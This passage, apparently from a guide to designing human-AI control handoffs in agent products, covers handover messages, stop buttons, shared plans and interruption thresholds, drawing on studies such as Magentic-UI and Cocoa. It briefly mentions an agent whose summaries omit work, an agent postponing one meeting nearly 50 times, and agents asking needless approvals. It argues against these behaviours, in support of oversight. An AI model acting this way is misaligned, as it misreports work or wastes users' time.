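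The agent treats a constraint as absolute. If a state is forbidden, the algorithm also rules out any earlier action that could lead there, however small the chance. Constraints also make planning faster. Combining all ten of the users' constraints eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28 per cent.

The guarantee depends on the agent having correct information, though. A rule that applies "when I'm in my office" fails if the agent is wrong about where its user is. Constraints for a modern scheduling assistant are safer when they depend on things software can check directly, such as the time of a meeting or the address of a recipient.

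### Handing a task to the user

A handover should begin at a safe point, when no task is half done. If an assistant is swapping one meeting room for another, it should finish or undo the swap before it stops, because otherwise the user may be left with two rooms or none.

The user then needs enough information to continue. Suppose the assistant is arranging twelve job interviews and finds a clash that it can't resolve:

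| What the user needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the assistant stopped | Two candidates can come only on Thursday at two, and there is one interview panel |
| The goal | Twelve interviews by the end of the week, all with the same panel |
| What is done | Nine candidates have confirmed their times |
| What is pending | One candidate hasn't replied to an offer of Wednesday at eleven |
| What can't be undone | The nine have their confirmations, and one has bought a train ticket |
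| The deadline | Noon tomorrow, when the room booking lapses |
| What happens if nobody answers | The assistant extends the booking by a day and asks the office manager |

The product should build its lists of finished and pending work from the calendar and sent mail, not from the agent's summary, which may leave things out.

The last row needs the most care because a user who doesn't reply hasn't given the assistant any new permission. The assistant should fall back on something the user has already allowed and can easily reverse. Extending a room booking meets both conditions, but picking one of the two candidates doesn't meet either. The deadline should be based on the harm that waiting would cause, as in the earlier calculation, so the user can see why it is noon and not five minutes from now.

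The office manager is an example of what Noessel calls an intermediary, someone who can help when the user can't take over immediately. The idea comes from vehicles, where a remote operator might steer until the driver is ready. In an office, a colleague who knows the work can fill the same role if the user has agreed beforehand. The Elves' strategies could likewise pass a decision to any person or agent able to make it.

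Noessel also recommends warning people well before a problem becomes critical. If the assistant can tell on Monday that Thursday's panel is nearly full, it should tell the user that day. The user can then take a minute between other tasks to decide what to do, and the handover may never be necessary.

A message with all seven items may be too long for a busy person. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try representative tasks with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. People generally succeeded, since the tasks were meant to be simple, but they ran into five barriers:

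- The agent's abilities didn't match what users expected.
- The agent assumed that users trusted it before it had earned that trust.
- It didn't adapt to different ways of working together.
- It produced too much communication.
- It couldn't judge its own abilities well enough to collaborate.

Because of the last barrier, an agent may hand over control at the wrong time, and because of the first, a user may not know when to take over. The fourth is a reason to put the decision at the top ("Which candidate gets Thursday at two?") and let the user open the rest. A user who has followed the task all morning can answer at once, while someone coming back after a day can read the details first.

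### Taking over

A takeover may come without any warning, so the product has to be ready for one at every moment. It should work roughly like this:

1. The user presses stop on whatever device is nearest. Software outside the model blocks all further actions, so that stopping doesn't depend on the agent reading and obeying a message.
2. The product cancels everything in the queue, including work that the agent has passed to other agents.
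3. The screen shows which actions had already taken effect and which ones the stop prevented.
4. The user gets the work as it stands, with a clear sign that they are now in control.
5. The agent stays stopped until the user gives control back.

With the stop button from the first step, the OpenClaw user would not have had to run to her computer. The second step matters because a message the agent scheduled earlier can still go out after the agent appears to have stopped.

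Stopping everything is too drastic when the user wants to change only one thing. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft system in which a person and an agent share a web browser. In one example, an employee asks the agent to book a seat on a shuttle bus. When the employee clicks a different seat in the agent's browser, the system immediately gives them control and displays a notice that they have it. After choosing the seat, they let the agent continue with the booking.

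Not every design allows this, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how an agent should respond to a takeover as an open question for designers. A scheduling assistant should let users take control without having to ask, because the calendar belongs to them.

For emergencies, Noessel advises making the necessary action obvious, for example with a large signal to grab the steering wheel, and holding regular drills so that people stay able to do it. Most office products don't need drills for tasks like arranging meetings, but they could invite each new user to stop the agent once during a harmless task. This takes a few seconds and shows users where the stop button is and whether it works on their phone.

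### Giving the task back

Handback gets less attention than handover, but it can go wrong just as easily. Three of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI were disappointed that it didn't take account of their changes to the plan. One complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

In the example from the first section, the assistant has offered a colleague Friday at ten for the weekly one-to-one. The user, unaware of this, drags the meeting to Wednesday and then returns control. The assistant should first compare the calendar with the version it last saw and check for any messages the user sent in the meantime. It would find that the new time conflicts with the open offer, and could reply: "You moved the one-to-one to Wednesday. Your colleague still has an offer of Friday at ten. Shall I withdraw it and send the new time?"

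This also gives the user a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it affects more work. The assistant should treat a single edit, like a single approval, as an exception rather than a new rule.

Both sides also need to agree on who leads next. Noessel, who calls this step takeback, recommends that people signal when they are ready for the agent to resume. A pause in typing isn't such a signal, because the user may just be reading. The user can also hand back only part of the work. For example, if they keep the one-to-one and return the rest of Thursday, the assistant should mark that meeting as the user's and leave it alone.

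Noessel also suggests a short period of reassurance after control returns to the agent. A scheduling assistant could show each of its next few actions as it happens, even if it normally reports them once a day. If the user took over because of a mistake, the assistant should also say what it will do differently, such as "I'll check both calendars before offering a time", which is more useful than an apology.

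### Sharing a plan

Handover, takeover and handback become easier if the person and the agent work from the same visible plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a plan into a document editor for scientific researchers. The agent proposes a list of steps, such as finding papers on a topic and then summarising them, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The agent stops when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can edit the result of any step, and if they change a step substantially, the agent replaces the later steps to fit.

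The plan therefore shows where each handover will happen before the work starts. A user arranging interviews could give the assistant the steps "find free hours" and "book rooms", and keep "decide who goes first" for themselves. The plan would also show how far the assistant had got, so the user wouldn't have to work it out.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat) and about as easy to use. They spent 34 per cent of the session just looking at the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with 54 per cent with chat. They edited about a third of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 17 per cent.

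However, their ratings of how useful the results were did not differ significantly. The study supports shared plans as a way to give people more control without making the product harder to use, but it doesn't show that shared plans produce better work.

The researchers also delegated less once they had more time. In the lab, most gave every step to the agent, either because they were curious about what it could do or because the session was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading, strategic decisions and developing new ideas. A product that learned its user's preferences on the first day could easily automate more than the user would later want.

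When a plan changes, the system also needs to keep a record of the old version. Some people who used Cocoa wanted to go back to steps it had removed, because the results were still useful. Likewise, a scheduling assistant that makes a new plan for Thursday should keep the old one, since colleagues may still have invitations based on it.

Magentic-UI also uses a shared plan, and its researchers tested how much a little human help would improve the results. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and a language model in place of the user, as in earlier test environments such as Collaborative Gym. Working alone, the agent answered 30.3 per cent of the questions correctly. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks.

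That is a large gain for so few questions, but asking alone would have achieved less, because the simulated user also commented on the plan before work began and supplied the final answer in the 18 per cent of tasks where the agent had none. Its extra information included a plan written by a person who had solved the task, which is much more than most users could offer. When the simulated user had no extra information but ran on a better model than the agent, the score was 42.6 per cent. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a current model would need less help with these questions. The result is probably most relevant to tasks where the user knows something the agent can't find out, which is common in scheduling.

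Real people found it harder to return to a task than a simulated user would. The twelve people in the Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Four found it easy to understand what had happened when they returned to a task, but two found it difficult, one of whom said it was hard to catch up after missing a moment. Two others asked for a summary of where each task stood. Several wanted to change a step the agent had completed and rerun the task from there, which would make taking over late much less of a problem.

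### Choosing the moment to interrupt

Even a useful question can come at a bad time. In a lecture on proactive systems, Mutlu says that whether a system should act, ask or wait depends on the user's attention, the consequences of an error, time pressure, how well the system knows the user, and practical limits such as screen space. Google Maps does all three. It changes the route automatically when a road is closed, asks when it finds a route that may save five minutes, and otherwise just displays the traffic.

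Deep concentration is a reason to wait before interrupting someone, but if an agent needs their answer to continue, waiting also delays the work. A programmer who is tracing a fault has many details in mind and may lose them if a coding agent interrupts. When a test run finishes, they have to look up anyway. Suppose the programmer loses ten minutes of concentration if interrupted while tracing the fault and two minutes if interrupted at such a break, and each minute that the agent sits idle takes up half a minute of the programmer's time later. Waiting for the break saves eight minutes, so it is worthwhile if the break comes within 16 minutes. If the agent can work on something else in the meantime, it can wait longer.

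These figures are guesses, but a team could measure them easily. It could have a coding agent make the same kinds of suggestion either immediately or after the next test run, choosing between the two at random. The team should record how long programmers take to resume what they were doing and how long the whole task takes. The share of suggestions they accept would be a poor measure by itself, because a programmer may accept one just to make it go away.

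Scerri and colleagues also point out that giving a user many decisions at once reduces the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. In the earlier example, if a second open question halves the reply rate to 0.05 a minute, waiting is worth 0.15 a minute instead of 0.3. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred to get several questions together rather than one at a time. An assistant can save questions that aren't urgent and ask them together at the next break.

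What the agent asks about matters as well. Magentic-UI gives each type of action a preset label of always, possibly or never irreversible. It asks before every action in the first group and has a model judge those in the second. In a study of twelve people, six still thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, and five wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague. The sample is too small to set a general rule, but the preference makes sense, because asking people what they want gives the agent information it lacks, while asking them to approve a harmless click only takes up their time.

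Mozannar and colleagues' system asked its user for help only after the other agents had tried and failed. They chose this rule after trying the system informally, because there was no clear record of when an interruption would have been right. The rule keeps interruptions rare, but it can be too strict. For example, an agent that doesn't know a user's budget should ask before searching for a restaurant, since searching won't reveal the budget.

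### Avoiding constant changes of mode

An assistant that changes modes too readily can be as tiring as one that asks too many questions. Suppose it estimates from recent corrections how often its user wants one-to-one meetings moved, and acts alone when the estimate is above 0.78. If the estimate goes from 0.76 to 0.80, 0.77, 0.81 and 0.75 over a few weeks, the assistant changes mode four times, and the user can no longer tell whether it will move a meeting on its own.

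Engineers usually solve this by setting separate thresholds for moving up and down, as a thermostat does to keep a boiler from switching on and off every minute. The assistant might start acting alone only when the estimate rises above 0.85 and go back to asking only when it falls below 0.70. Between those values it stays in its current mode, so the same five estimates would cause no changes.

The more a change of mode disturbs the user, the further apart the thresholds should be. In the earlier example, acting was worth $p$ and asking was worth $0.7 + 0.1p$. These are equal when $p$ is about 0.78, and being in the wrong mode loses 0.09 per decision for every 0.1 between the estimate of $p$ and that point. Suppose each change of mode brings a loss of 0.2, the same as a question, and the new estimate is likely to hold for three decisions. A change is worthwhile only if it gains more than 0.2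 / 3, or about 0.067, per decision. The estimate therefore has to be about 0.07 above or below 0.78, which gives the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.85.

The gap shouldn't delay a response to a serious mistake. If the assistant sends a confidential agenda to the wrong client, it should immediately go back to asking before it acts, regardless of its average. Moving to more autonomy can be slower, and the assistant should get the user's agreement first. The gap also shouldn't apply to permission. If the user withdraws permission to write to clients, the assistant must stop immediately.

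Separate thresholds won't stop an agent from repeating small steps in the same direction, as the Electric Elves agent did when it postponed one meeting almost 50 times. To prevent this, the agent has to count the steps it has already taken. The later version of Electric Elves gave each postponement of a meeting a larger penalty than the last, which effectively ruled out a fourth.
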